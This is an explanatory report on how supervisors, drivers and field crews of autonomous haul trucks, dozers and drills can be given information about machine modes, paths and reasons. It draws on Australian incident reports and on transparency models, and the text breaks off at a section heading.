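# Explainability for human supervisors of autonomous industrial vehicles

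## How autonomous industrial vehicles are supervised

Autonomous industrial vehicles are haul trucks, loaders, dozers, drills, tractors and similar machines that do some or all of their work without a driver on board. The largest fleets move ore, coal and waste rock at open-pit mines. A controller at a screen, sometimes in a city far from the mine, assigns work to the machines and deals with stoppages, while crews at the mine repair trucks, maintain the roads and drive the manned vehicles that share the site. Explainability means giving these supervisors enough information about what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next, so that they can step in at the right time and in the right way.

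An autonomous haulage system, as mines use the term, consists of driverless trucks and the positioning, radio network, traffic control and control-room software that run them. Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, introduced its commercial system in 2008 and in April 2026 commissioned its 1,000th truck of the largest size class, which can carry 290 tonnes (Nordqvist, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do*, 2026).

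Fleets of driverless haul trucks have grown quickly, and almost all the recent growth has been in China. The world had 1,070 of these trucks in 2022, about two-thirds of them in Australia, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a white paper for an Australian coal research programme. The trade site Mining Technology, using counts by the data firm GlobalData, reported 2,080 in July 2024 and 3,832 in July 2025, and expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) already lists 5,684 in July 2026, with 3,843 in China. The 2026 total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have a driver, so the number running driverless is probably somewhat lower. If the 2025 and 2026 counts followed the same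 rules, China accounts for about 95% of the year's increase.

The Chinese supplier CiDi reported shipping more than 1,900 autonomous trucks by August 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). Its competitor Eacon reported installing its system on more than 1,500 battery-electric trucks by October (Edstrom, 2026, *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*). But driverless machines are still a small minority. Robarts (2025), in *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, reported an estimate that 4.2% of haul trucks, surface drills, and underground trucks and loaders combined were autonomous, remotely driven or autonomous-ready.

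Much of the detailed evidence about supervision comes from Australia, which had only about a quarter of the trucks in July 2025, and staffing may differ a good deal elsewhere. An Australian controller quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues described looking after 25 trucks on average. CiDi, a vendor, says one person can monitor around 100, but that figure is its claim about what is possible rather than an observed workload.

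### One truck through one cycle

A haul truck repeats the same cycle of collecting a load from an excavator, carrying it to a dump or crusher, and tipping it. It works inside an autonomous operating zone, a designated area where machines may run without drivers.

The cycle begins when dispatch software assigns trucks to excavators and dumps, or when the controller directs a truck by hand. The software then uses a digital map of the mine to pick a route and reserves a stretch of road, called the permission line, for the truck. Screens in the control room and in manned vehicles show this line as the truck's intended path, so a line that bends right at an intersection means the truck is about to turn right.

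On the road the truck steers and brakes by itself. It finds its position by satellite and scans its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (2026), a review of research on mine planning, describes using these sensors to detect obstacles, map terrain and keep to the lane. Trucks have still lost grip and slid on roads that a water cart had just sprayed.

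Manned vehicles in the zone carry equipment that broadcasts their position. The system projects a boundary around each one, which mine workers sometimes call a safety bubble. When a bubble crosses a truck's lane, the truck brakes. This protection is useful but limited, because a loaded truck can't stop instantly.

The truck has to manoeuvre into position under the excavator's bucket, and the digital map of this area may not match the actual ground. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the Western Australian safety regulator WorkSafe WA, describes a controller sending a truck right at an intersection and round a loop to bring it under the bucket. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked it on the ground, and the driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck would turn.

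Tipping is usually automatic too, but when an assignment fails, the controller may have to tip the load remotely. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a mine where controllers had to check the signal lights at the dump before doing this, because their command overrode the truck and left the check to them.

If a light vehicle pulls up too close to the truck's lane on the way back, the truck stops. Once the vehicle drives off, the truck may resume without any action from the control room. If the truck has lost its radio link or developed a fault, someone has to recover it, either by restarting it from the control room or by going out and driving it manually. Both carry risks. Western Australia's code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), lists among them restarting a vehicle remotely "from a position without appropriate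 situational awareness", where the person restarting it may not know whether anyone is standing next to it.

Each truck controls its own second-by-second driving, and the central software does most of the traffic planning. People decide what the map should contain, which areas are open, whether trucks should slow down for wet roads, and what to do when a stopped truck doesn't resume on its own.

### Modes

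A mode is the operating state that determines how the machine will behave. Four matter most for haul trucks.

| Mode | What the truck does | What it means for someone nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Drives and works without operator interaction, although a controller may set its destination | It can move at any time |
| Exception | Stands with its brakes on because the system has detected a problem | It may set off by itself when the problem clears, so it is unsafe to approach |
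| Suspended | Stands still with autonomous operation on hold | This is the state to confirm before approaching |
| Manual | Moves under the control of a person in the cab | A driver is responsible for it |

Exception mode and suspended mode are easy to confuse because a truck in either mode looks parked from the ground. The modes differ in what the truck does next, and a person can only learn which mode it is in from an indicator, such as the truck's status lights, or from someone who can see the mode on a screen. Workers have boarded trucks in exception mode that then started moving.

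The Western Australian code also defines a "safe state" as any condition, with the machine running or shut down, in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues. A truck can therefore be in a safe state while driving, and a stopped truck isn't necessarily safe to climb.

Modes can also change by accident. The code lists inadvertent switching between autonomous and other modes as a risk, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a person in the cab who accidentally put a truck into manual 15 seconds before it ran up onto the roadside bank.

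### What each person can see

*Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) gives an unusually close account of the jobs involved. Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four Australian mining companies over six years, interviewed more than 100 people and spent five months working as a controller, which few researchers who describe the job have done. The sample isn't random and includes rooms running manned fleets.

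The controller runs the fleet against the day's plan, allocates machines, answers the radio and responds to alarms. In a mine with drivers, the drivers make much of the moment-to-moment judgement. Chirgwin argues that in a driverless pit the controller is effectively the operator too, and relies on the system for information about what is happening there. Chirgwin counted 232 tasks connected with running a mining fleet and found that the controller was responsible for 52 of them, while no other role was responsible for more than 17.

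Map builder, or "builder", is a newer job. The builder maintains the digital model of the mine, including its roads and working areas, and takes some of the controller's radio calls. An in-field builder supports this work from outside the control room. The trucks use the model to drive, and when an excavator moves or a crew opens a new road, the model is wrong until somebody updates it.

From the control room, a controller can see every truck's position, assignment and mode, and where the traffic is heading, which nobody in the pit can see. But the controller has no direct contact with the mine. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in New South Wales, points out that removing operators from machines also removes what they saw, heard, felt and smelled, which gave early warning of developing faults. A driver can feel a wheel slip or smell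 hot brakes, but a controller learns that a ramp is slippery only if a sensor registers it or someone on the ramp calls in. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the general move to remote centres makes this loss of sensory information worse. Rio Tinto, for example, monitors the trucks at its Western Australian iron ore mines from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

Field crew can see mud, a rock on the haul road or a leaking hose, but they generally can't see the traffic plan. They also make decisions that the trucks depend on. At one mine, people in light vehicles had to virtually lock a working area to keep driverless trucks out. When they forgot, or didn't press the button properly, trucks drove in.

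Drivers of manned vehicles, such as graders, water carts and light utility vehicles, can see the road ahead and have a site awareness display in the cab, which shows where the autonomous machines are and where their permission lines run. Around a driverless truck, they rely on this display, the truck's lights and the rules of the road, which may require them to give way. They can't make eye contact or discuss over the radio who goes first, as they could with a human truck driver.

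Burgess-Limerick and colleagues call the result distributed situation awareness, meaning that the knowledge needed to run the pit safely is spread across people and computers, and no single one has all of it. In practice, most of what a supervisor needs explained is already recorded in another part of the system.

### Machines that people drive for part of the cycle

In driverless haulage, software does most of the routine driving. Many other industrial machines are semi-autonomous, and a person drives them remotely for some of the work.

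The operator of an underground loader fills the bucket by remote control while watching video, then switches the loader to autonomous mode. It drives to the dump, tips and returns to the next loading point the operator has chosen. At the Northparkes mine in Australia, crews found that one person could run four loaders, but three was better because four was too tiring. While the operator fills one bucket, the other two loaders travel unattended, so the screen has to be designed to help the operator catch up on what each machine is doing. Mines usually keep all other people and vehicles out of the loaders' area, so there are usually no nearby drivers to inform.

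Dozers follow a similar pattern at some surface coal mines. The operator drives the first push remotely, and the dozer then repeats it in the same strip until the job is finished or it has made 12 passes, after which the operator must reconnect. One person may watch up to four dozers. Drill rigs tend to move more slowly and less often, and one workstation can control three. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe one design with a games controller whose buttons have different functions in drill, setup and travel modes, so an operator who loses track of the mode can give the wrong command.

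Autonomous tractors raise the same questions on farms. An Australian agricultural *Code of Practice* (2021) covers field machinery with autonomous functions, including machines that are autonomous for only part of their work. A farm may have no control room or separate field crew, so one person can end up controlling the machines, building the maps and making repairs. Yard vehicles, which move trailers and containers around ports and depots, travel short distances on paved ground, but their supervisor still has to know whether a stationary vehicle has finished its task, has failed or is about to move.

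### The terms that matter

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. When a truck stops because a grader's bubble overlaps its lane, for example, the controller perceives that the truck has stopped, understands that the grader caused the stop and that the truck is in exception mode, and anticipates that it will pull away once the grader leaves. The third level matters most to a mechanic walking towards the truck, because the truck could start moving again. The international standard for autonomous earth-moving machines, ISO 17757, as the NSW Resources Regulator reproduces it, requires only the first two levels and lists the third as something awareness "could include".

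Transparency is how far an interface lets a person see what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. It is a property of the whole display, and a permission line on a map contributes to it continuously. An explanation is a specific statement of why the machine acted, stopped or chose one option over another, such as "stopped for grader at the north ramp". An interface can have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, a map may show the controller many moving trucks but not why one of them has halted.

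Operating limits are the conditions of road, weather, sensing and communication within which the machine is designed to work safely. Under the Western Australian code, mine planners should understand the limitations of the technology, and workers should know what will change when conditions change and how to recognise a machine that isn't working as intended.

Trust matters because people adjust their behaviour to what they think the machine will do. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches the machine's reliability in the current conditions. A driver might reasonably expect a truck to stop for an obstacle on a dry, level road, but should be less confident that it will stop on a wet ramp. Over-trust is reliance beyond what the machine can do, such as driving across its path on the assumption that it will always brake in time. People can also trust the machine too little, as when a controller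 treats every automatic stop as a false alarm or slows a whole fleet unnecessarily.

Explaining a decision to a supervisor in real time is a different task from explaining a model to its engineers. An engineer who wants to know why the perception software keeps mistaking dust for a solid object may have days to replay the sensor records, compare hundreds of stops and look inside the model to see which inputs drove the result. A supervisor with a stopped truck and a queue forming behind it needs a short explanation of what the system detected, whether the truck will restart by itself, and whether someone needs to go and look. At Northparkes, the designers cut the number of fault messages sent to loader operators because many of them had helped engineers during commissioning but were irrelevant to running the loader.

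## What accident reports show about missing or misread information

Most of the public detail on incidents involving driverless haul trucks comes from Western Australia, where the mining regulator published 53 short summaries of incidents that mines reported between January 2010 and May 2021. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, most of them at the University of Queensland, reviewed the summaries to identify how these systems fail. In the most common type, with 18 incidents, a manned vehicle entered the permission line of an autonomous truck, which then braked. The vehicles collided in seven of the 18. In another ten incidents, trucks lost traction, which the researchers associate with wet roads. They don't tally the rest, and some had nothing to do with automation, such as a lightning strike that made a truck's tyre explode.

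These counts can't be turned into rates because the summaries don't record how many hours the trucks ran or how often they met manned vehicles. Seven collisions out of 18 doesn't mean that an encroachment has a 39% chance of ending in a crash, since encroachments that end harmlessly are probably much less likely to reach the regulator. The fleet was also growing quickly, so incidents could rise even as the risk per truck fell. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) partly avoids this problem by using 998 incidents from a single Western Australian mine to compare frequencies for driverless and manned trucks.

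The summaries are also only a few sentences long, and the regulator wrote some of them while an investigation was still running. A reader rarely learns exactly what was on a driver's screen at the time. Four accidents, three from Western Australia and one from New South Wales, have enough extra detail to work out roughly who knew what and when.

### An unmarked turn, August 2014

The unsigned turning loop described earlier led to one of the seven collisions. The mine hadn't told drivers what the loop was for. On a night shift in August 2014, a controller assigned a truck to it. From then on, the control system had the truck's route on record, and the controller had reason to expect a right turn. Nothing on the road warned the driver of an oncoming water cart that the truck would turn.

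The water cart had a site awareness display for following the truck's path, but WorkSafe WA found that the driver "was not fully aware" of that path at the time. The driver tried to get out of the way after recognising it. The truck also detected the cart, but the truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The driver had minor injuries.

"Not fully aware" may mean that the driver was watching the road and missed the permission line on the screen, or that the driver saw it and misunderstood it. The regulator's account doesn't make clear which happened. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues count the case as an encroachment by the manned vehicle and see a loss of situation awareness in it. That seems a little unfair to the driver, because the truck turned across the cart's path at a junction that wasn't visible.

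### A wrong diagnosis, December 2019

This accident began with the failure of a communications trailer, which provided wireless coverage for the haulage system. Two autonomous trucks stopped. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their radio link and couldn't resume by themselves, so they sent two operators to recover the trucks manually. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) adds that someone gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

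In fact, some light vehicles nearby had lost their link, but the two trucks had not. The safety bubbles around those vehicles were holding the trucks in exception mode. The operators were about to board when someone deactivated the last of the light vehicles, which removed its bubble and the reason for the stop. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

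Knowing the mode and the cause of the stop would probably have kept the operators away from the trucks. The trucks' status lights displayed the mode, but the operators didn't observe it. WorkSafe WA doesn't report whether any screen showed the cause of the stop. Whoever deactivated the last vehicle presumably didn't know that this would release two trucks. The regulator also thought that earlier communication problems might have made the operators less alert to the danger.

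The regulator's first summary of the incident, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, contains the same wrong diagnosis, that two trucks had "lost communication". A researcher with only that summary would have classified the case as a radio failure, but the more important problem was that nobody understood why the trucks had stopped.

### A truck that was not yet broadcasting, October 2018

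There is less evidence for the third case, only a short summary and some additional explanation from Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. An autonomous truck had stopped on a ramp, leaving a single lane for other autonomous trucks to pass. A worker arrived, restarted the truck and drove it manually up the ramp into the path of a passing truck, and the two made contact.

After a restart, the truck began broadcasting its position only after a delay. The driver had no indication of this in the cab and couldn't see the other truck coming up from behind. The passing truck therefore couldn't stop when the restarted one moved into its lane. It isn't clear how long the delay lasted, or whether the driver knew that trucks were using the passing lane.

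Every component worked as intended. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues use this collision and the boarding incident to argue that mines shouldn't rely only on risk assessments of which part might fail. They recommend adding techniques such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which is used to find dangerous interactions between parts that are all working.

### A supervisor busy with another machine, May 2019

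The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) is much more detailed than any of the Western Australian reports. Three dozers at the Wilpinjong coal mine were pushing waste rock and soil along parallel strips called slots. A trainee was supervising them from a remote station while an experienced operator gave instruction. A manned excavator was working along the rock wall behind the slots, inside the same controlled area.

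| Time on 27 May | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | A bank of earth separates the excavator's area from slot 16 | The excavator operator sees the bank |
| After a meal break at about 12.30 pm | The operator and the remote team discuss the rest of the shift | Nobody goes through where each dozer is working, and the operator assumes that all three are at the southern end |
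| 1.30 pm | The excavator starts working south, towards slot 16 | The trainee has no map position for the excavator, and piled earth limits the operator's view of the dozers |
| Just before 1.40 pm | One dozer stops pushing, and the trainee switches to it to find the fault | The dozer in slot 16 appears only in a small side panel |
| About 1.40 pm | The excavator passes the end of the bank, and the dozer reverses into it | The excavator is facing away from the slot |
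| 14 seconds later | The dozer stops after its tracks slip | The operator has been trying to get through on a busy radio channel |

The dozer hit the excavator several times as it continued towards its programmed coordinates. It stopped because the control system detected the tracks slipping, and nothing in the regulator's account suggests that the system detected the collision itself. The operator was unhurt but needed help to get out because the impact had damaged the ladder.

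Two tracking systems could have shared the excavator's location, but the excavator didn't have one of them, and a damaged sensor had disabled the other. The mine also had cameras covering the whole area, but nobody had reset them, and their feed shared a screen with other software.

The regulator concluded that the trainee couldn't see the excavator's location. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, who reproduce the camera views from just before the impact, conclude that the necessary video was available but badly presented. Both conclusions are probably right. The only sign of the excavator was a small picture from a machine that the trainee hadn't selected, with no map symbol or alarm. It would be unreasonable to expect someone looking for a fault on one dozer to keep checking the side panel for video from another dozer.

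### Four ways for information to fail

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues attribute many of the collisions and near misses to a loss of situation awareness. This category covers both drivers who never received a piece of information and drivers who received it and carried on regardless, and the two need different remedies. It helps to separate information that was absent, present but unnoticed, misread, or read correctly but trusted too far.

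The driver of the restarted truck lacked information, because there was no sign that the truck wasn't broadcasting. Most of the traction losses probably also involved missing information, because the control room may not have known how wet the road was. In July 2017 an empty truck lost grip on a curved ramp at 47 km/h. It slowed to 9 km/h while still in its lane, then left its programmed path, braked hard and slid into the bank at the side. The initial investigation pointed to overwatering, and engineers found that the truck had "operated as designed".

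Rain had a similar effect in March 2019 at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, where an empty truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The speeds were only about 14 and 27 km/h, according to the Mining.com article *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*. The Western Australian regulator called it critical that local conditions "are verified", in comments that the trade site Fully Loaded published that year. This makes the control room responsible for verifying conditions, and it depends on someone in the pit to check them.

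The status lights in the boarding incident and the side-panel video at Wilpinjong were present but went unnoticed. Drivers of manned vehicles also have to look away from the road to read their display. In December 2014, a light vehicle and an autonomous truck stopped about four metres apart at a Y-intersection. The light vehicle's driver had been concentrating on the site awareness display, which sat between the front seats, outside the driver's normal field of view. In January 2015, another driver saw an approaching truck's lights and looked for its permission line on the screen. The system had the line, but the driver couldn't find it on the screen and zoomed out. Before the line came into view, the driver saw the headlights turning as both vehicles entered the intersection. They stopped 5 to 10 metres apart.

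In June 2019, a water cart driver misread a truck's position on the display's map. The driver was relying on the map because a light tower was shining at the windscreen and obscuring the intersection. The cart stopped three metres from the truck. People can also misread lights. *Coal Periodical September 2023*, from the regulator Resources Safety & Health Queensland (RSHQ), describes a driver who mistook the flashing blue light on a haul truck for a turn signal and pulled out in front of it. The regulator doesn't describe that truck as autonomous, but the mistake would be just as easy to make with a light meant to show a truck's mode.

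Some cases don't fit into one group. In March 2016 a water cart driver saw an autonomous truck on the screen, judged that there was enough room, and kept going. The truck braked, its wheels locked and the two vehicles made contact. The driver evidently knew the truck was there but wrongly predicted what would happen next, and may have assumed that the truck could always stop.

### Drivers who expect the truck to stop

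The clearest candidate for over-trust is a near miss from January 2018. An autonomous truck had its permission line out for a right turn and was beginning to turn when a light vehicle came from the opposite direction. The truck braked to a stop. The light vehicle, which should have given way, drove through the intersection and passed within 10 metres of the truck. Its driver didn't stop, call a mayday or report the incident. The summary is based on replays.

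Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone could fail to notice a haul truck at that distance. They think it more likely that the driver went through deliberately, trusting the truck to stop. This is plausible, but they infer it from the driver's behaviour, and the summary contains nothing from the driver. The driver might instead have noticed the truck too late, decided that accelerating away was safest, and kept quiet to avoid trouble. One near miss also can't show how common over-trust is.

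This example is uncertain, but the mechanism is still worrying. A driver who cuts across a truck and sees it stop has some reason to expect it to stop next time. On a dry road, this habit may do no more than reduce production. On a wet ramp, the truck may brake as designed and still slide into the driver's vehicle. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think this combination could plausibly kill someone.

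A driver who already knows where the truck is going needs to know when it can't stop, and needs the mine to enforce its give-way rules. A clearer permission line wouldn't help this driver. Replays help with enforcement because they can show near misses that nobody reports.

### What an explanation could have prevented

The judgements in this table are estimates because these accidents cannot be rerun with a better display. They also depend on people noticing the information, which several people failed to do at the time.

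| Incident | Could better information have prevented it? | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Water cart, 2014 | Probably, if the driver had learned of the turn before it began | A marked intersection, and a check before releasing a new road |
| Boarding, 2019 | Probably, if staff had known why the trucks had stopped and what would restart them | Putting the trucks into suspended mode before anyone approached |
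| Restarted truck, 2018 | Possibly, with a cab warning that the truck wasn't broadcasting yet | A block on driving off until broadcasting began, or a closed passing lane |
| Dozer, 2019 | Partly, if the excavator operator had known where each dozer was | An automatic stop near manned machines, or an intact barrier |
| Light vehicle, 2018 | Probably not | Enforcement of give-way rules, and training on when trucks can't stop |
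| Slides on wet roads | Some of them, if controllers had known about the road surface | Less water on the ramps, and lower speeds after watering or rain |

Only the boarding incident clearly called for an explanation in the strict sense, a statement of why the machine had stopped. A message such as "Held by a light vehicle that has lost communication, will resume when it clears" would have contradicted what the staff believed, and it would have reached them in time because the operators still had to travel to the trucks. The water cart driver needed to know the truck's path, and the driver of the restarted truck needed to know its status. Path and status are simpler to display than reasons, and most of the collisions in the records seem to involve a need for this simpler information.

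Timing limits how much this information can help. At 40 km/h a truck covers about 11 metres every second, so a message that appears after the truck has begun to turn is almost useless to an oncoming driver. At Wilpinjong, the conversation after the meal break, at least ten minutes before the collision, was a good opportunity to share such information. By the time the excavator entered the slot, the useful response was to stop the dozer automatically.

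The mine eventually installed a collision avoidance system. An earlier risk assessment had identified this as a possible control, but the mine had decided that it wasn't reasonably practicable. High-precision satellite positioning now triggers an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator and a stop at 20 metres. Anyone entering the area must carry a portable device that can stop every dozer within 400 metres. The mine also gave its area cameras a dedicated screen and required at least two slots between manned machines and a working dozer. The NSW Resources Regulator concluded that mines should always question the use of procedures where they know that a hard barrier or an engineering control exists.

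*Principal hazard* (2025), a fact sheet from the NSW Resources Regulator on collisions involving autonomous equipment, shows the same preference. Its five critical controls are mine layout, separation, proximity detection with collision avoidance, fit-for-purpose systems, and isolation. None of them deals directly with what information a machine should give people, although "fit-for-purpose" could presumably include the interface. This order of priorities seems roughly right for preventing deaths, but it leaves a gap wherever people have to work close to the machines, because a recovery crew can only isolate a truck safely if it knows what state the truck is in.

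Better information also doesn't help when the underlying data are wrong. In May 2018, someone incorrectly updated the digital boundary for an autonomous drill rig. The rig crossed a line of cones marking the correct boundary and entered an area where a manned drill was working. People nearby saw it and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from the other drill. If the rig had displayed its plan and reasons, they would have been consistent with the wrong boundary, and someone would still have had to be there to see the cones.

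### Incidents since 2021

The clearest later case happened in August 2023 at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. Communications failed on an autonomous truck circuit, and an excavator operator put the bucket on the ground and got out of the cab. Communications came back while the operator was returning. A truck already in position for loading began reversing towards the excavator, and the operator couldn't move the boom away in time. The truck damaged the excavator's arm, but nobody was hurt.

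RSHQ's *Coal Periodical October 2023* (2023) doesn't record who knew that the link had returned, or whether the operator had any warning before the truck moved. RSHQ asks other mines whether an alarm sounds before trucks start up after an outage, whether the control room has to speak to the operators on the circuit first, and whether they have considered equipment that can recognise when an excavator operator isn't in the seat. The truck's software may not have been able to detect that the operator was on the ground. If so, explaining to the operator that the truck was about to move was necessary but would have solved only part of the problem.

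The Queensland chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the collision didn't involve any equipment defects (*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*). A union safety representative told the same publication that it showed "a failure in safety systems". Both statements can be true, because equipment can work as designed within a system that lets a truck restart beside someone on foot.

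In February 2019, ten months before the boarding incident, an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when its wireless link failed, then reversed into a parked truck after coverage returned. The company's chief executive said that no failure of the autonomous system caused the collision, though Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think a communications error of some kind was involved. These are only three cases, but in each one a truck that had been standing still during a communications outage moved when somebody or something was in its way. People seem to have a particular need to know what will move next when a system is recovering from an outage.

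Some recent records can be mistaken for new accidents involving autonomous vehicles. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary week ending 4 April 2025* (2025) includes the 2014 water cart collision. A death at Queensland's Peak Downs mine in July 2026 involved a haul truck and a light vehicle, but the truck had a driver, according to RSHQ's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026).

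There seems to be no count of incident summaries for 2022 to 2026 comparable to the earlier count of 53. Western Australia now publishes its summaries in monthly editions, such as WorkSafe WA's *Incident Summary March 2026 edition* (2026), which combine brief accounts of incidents with advice on prevention. The shortage of well-documented cases after 2021 is therefore only weak evidence that such accidents have become rarer. All the known cases are Australian, but most of the world's driverless haul trucks now operate in China.

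## What a machine should tell people about its mode, path and plans

A common starting point for deciding what an autonomous machine should show people is a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, began with the three levels of situation awareness and set out the information about a machine that would support each one:

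- Level 1 is what the machine is doing and plans to do, including its current state and its goal.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it had to work within.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, including how likely the plan is to succeed.

For a haul truck, level 1 might be "loaded, heading for the crusher by the north ramp". Level 2 might be "south ramp closed", and level 3 "arriving in six minutes, two trucks already waiting". The 2014 model includes uncertainty about these predictions in level 3. In later experiments, researchers treated uncertainty as a separate item so they could compare displays with and without it.

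Chen and colleagues argue that the levels of transparency don't have to build on one another as the levels of situation awareness do. A person must notice a truck before anticipating what it will do, but someone short of time may need only the machine's proposed action and the likely outcome. A driver approaching an intersection, for example, has little time, and it hardly matters to them why the dispatch software chose the crusher.

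The model needs some additions before it suits a mine. Chen and colleagues developed it for an operator who works alongside a robot or directs several unmanned vehicles, so it covers what that operator should know about the machine, but not what the operator should do or how soon. Many people in a pit aren't operating the truck and mainly want to know whether they have to keep out of its way.

### Three people and one stopped truck

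Suppose a loaded truck has stopped on a ramp because a grader's safety bubble overlaps its lane, and a technician is on the way to check a leaking hose on the truck. The table adds "What must I do?" and "By when?" to the questions the model covers.

| Question | Controller | Grader driver | Technician about to board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Standing on the north ramp in exception mode, with two trucks queuing behind it | Standing behind you, able to move | Standing in exception mode, so unsafe to board |
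| Why? | The grader's bubble overlaps its lane | Your bubble overlaps its lane | It is waiting for a vehicle that could leave at any time |
| What next? | It will resume by itself when the grader leaves | It will drive up the ramp along this line when you leave | It may move without a new command |
| What must I do? | Suspend it, then tell the other two | Stay put until the controller confirms that it is suspended | Stay clear until the controller confirms suspended mode and the truck's lights agree |
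| By when? | Before the technician arrives | Before driving off | Before approaching on foot |

The grader driver's column is the least obvious. A screen that showed only "You are blocking truck 12" would probably prompt a considerate driver to move, releasing the truck just as the technician reached it. Something similar happened in the December 2019 boarding incident, when somebody deactivated the last light vehicle. The right instruction depends on where the technician is, so the software can't give it unless somebody has recorded the technician's job.

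People also need different amounts of detail. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, sort users largely by role and expertise, with simple explanations for ordinary users, more specialised ones for trained operators and the most detail about the underlying model for developers. Sorting by expertise works less well in a pit, where the technician may know more about the truck's electronics than anyone in the control room but still needs the shortest answer, which is whether it's safe to board.

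### Mode lights and screen labels

A mode light is useful because someone standing near the truck can read it without a screen or a radio. But it can show only that the truck is in exception mode, not what would end that mode. People also have to look at the light and remember the code. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce the regulator's list of contributory causes for the boarding incident, which includes a "lack of understanding or clarity" about what trucks do in each mode.

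The word "exception" probably doesn't help. An engineer takes it to mean that something has interrupted normal operation, but a mechanic wouldn't know from it that the truck might drive away. "Waiting, may move" would be a better screen label, and "Held until released" would be clearer than "Suspended".

Colour alone is a weak way to distinguish modes. Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, combined colour, shape and text on a screen for supervising a crop sprayer, so that people could recognise a warning despite glare or difficulty telling colours apart. The lights on a truck could similarly differ in position or flashing pattern as well as colour.

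One signal can convey only so much, though. Chen and colleagues describe an experimental icon that used panels, colours and positions to show five kinds of evidence about a system's trustworthiness. They warn that users would have trouble remembering the combinations, and that two different states could look nearly identical. Someone on foot needs to tell "may move" from "held" more than they need to identify every mode the software uses.

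On the drill rig with the games controller, the buttons change function with the mode, and the control directions are also inconsistent. The operator moves the control up to raise the drill string, the jacks or the deck, but down to raise the mast. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think this inconsistency could lead to errors, and recommend keeping the current mode obvious to the operator. A label in the corner of a crowded screen probably isn't obvious enough.

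### Permission lines

A permission line shows a plan efficiently, because a driver can see where the truck will go without reading anything. But it doesn't show when the truck will get there or whether it could stop if something got in the way. The water cart driver who collided with a truck in March 2016 had seen the truck on the screen and thought there was enough room.

Chen and colleagues describe a prototype control screen for unmanned vehicles that draws possible routes as dashed lines and makes them solid once the operator confirms the plan. A haulage display could similarly draw the reserved stretch of road as a solid line and the likely next stretch as a dashed one, which would give oncoming drivers earlier notice of a turn. But dispatch software changes its plans often, and drivers who see the dashed line change repeatedly may learn to ignore it.

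Another option is to mark where the truck will be in five or ten seconds, though this may not help. In an air traffic control study that Chen and colleagues summarise, a display of uncertainty helped people judge the situation, but adding the projected path didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

No published experiments seem to compare different designs of permission line. After visiting mines in four countries, Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommended using simulations with people in the loop to improve interfaces (*Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, 2023). The University of Queensland's *Proximity advisory information interface design* project has already used a haul-truck simulator to evaluate displays that warn drivers about nearby vehicles. A similar experiment could measure how early drivers notice that an autonomous truck is about to turn.

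People on foot have no site awareness display, so the truck itself has to show them what it will do. Some warehouse vehicles project a light onto the floor in their direction of travel, but this light would be hard to see on a haul road in sunlight. There seems to be little evidence about displays of intended movement on port and forestry machines.

### Confirming a mode change

A confirmation step can catch some accidental mode changes, but "Are you sure?" gives the supervisor no new information. A better prompt would name the machine, its current mode and the consequence, such as "Release truck 12? It will drive up the north ramp immediately."

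A person's action may affect a machine they aren't thinking about. Whoever deactivated the last light vehicle in the boarding incident would have needed a message such as "Removing this vehicle will allow trucks 7 and 9 to move". The system would also have needed to block the action while people were near the trucks, because someone who believed that the trucks had lost their radio link might well dismiss the message.

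Software should require confirmation before releasing a machine, but not before stopping one. An unnecessary stop reduces production and may leave a truck standing in an awkward place, but a delayed stop can be fatal. The screen should also show the mode that the truck reports, rather than the mode the controller has requested. Otherwise, if the radio link fails after the controller presses "suspend", the screen could show "Suspended" while the truck is still driving.

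Requests for confirmation lose their value if they appear too often. Horberry and Cooke, in *Collision Detection and Proximity Warning Systems for Mobile Mining Equipment*, studied a system at an underground gold mine in Queensland that asked drivers to touch the screen each time it detected another vehicle. They filmed 10 operators over 20 sessions of two to four hours. In the preliminary results, drivers often glanced at the screen but didn't touch it, so a missing touch didn't mean that the driver had missed the warning. A driver can also clear a message out of habit without taking it in.

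### Map scale and screen placement

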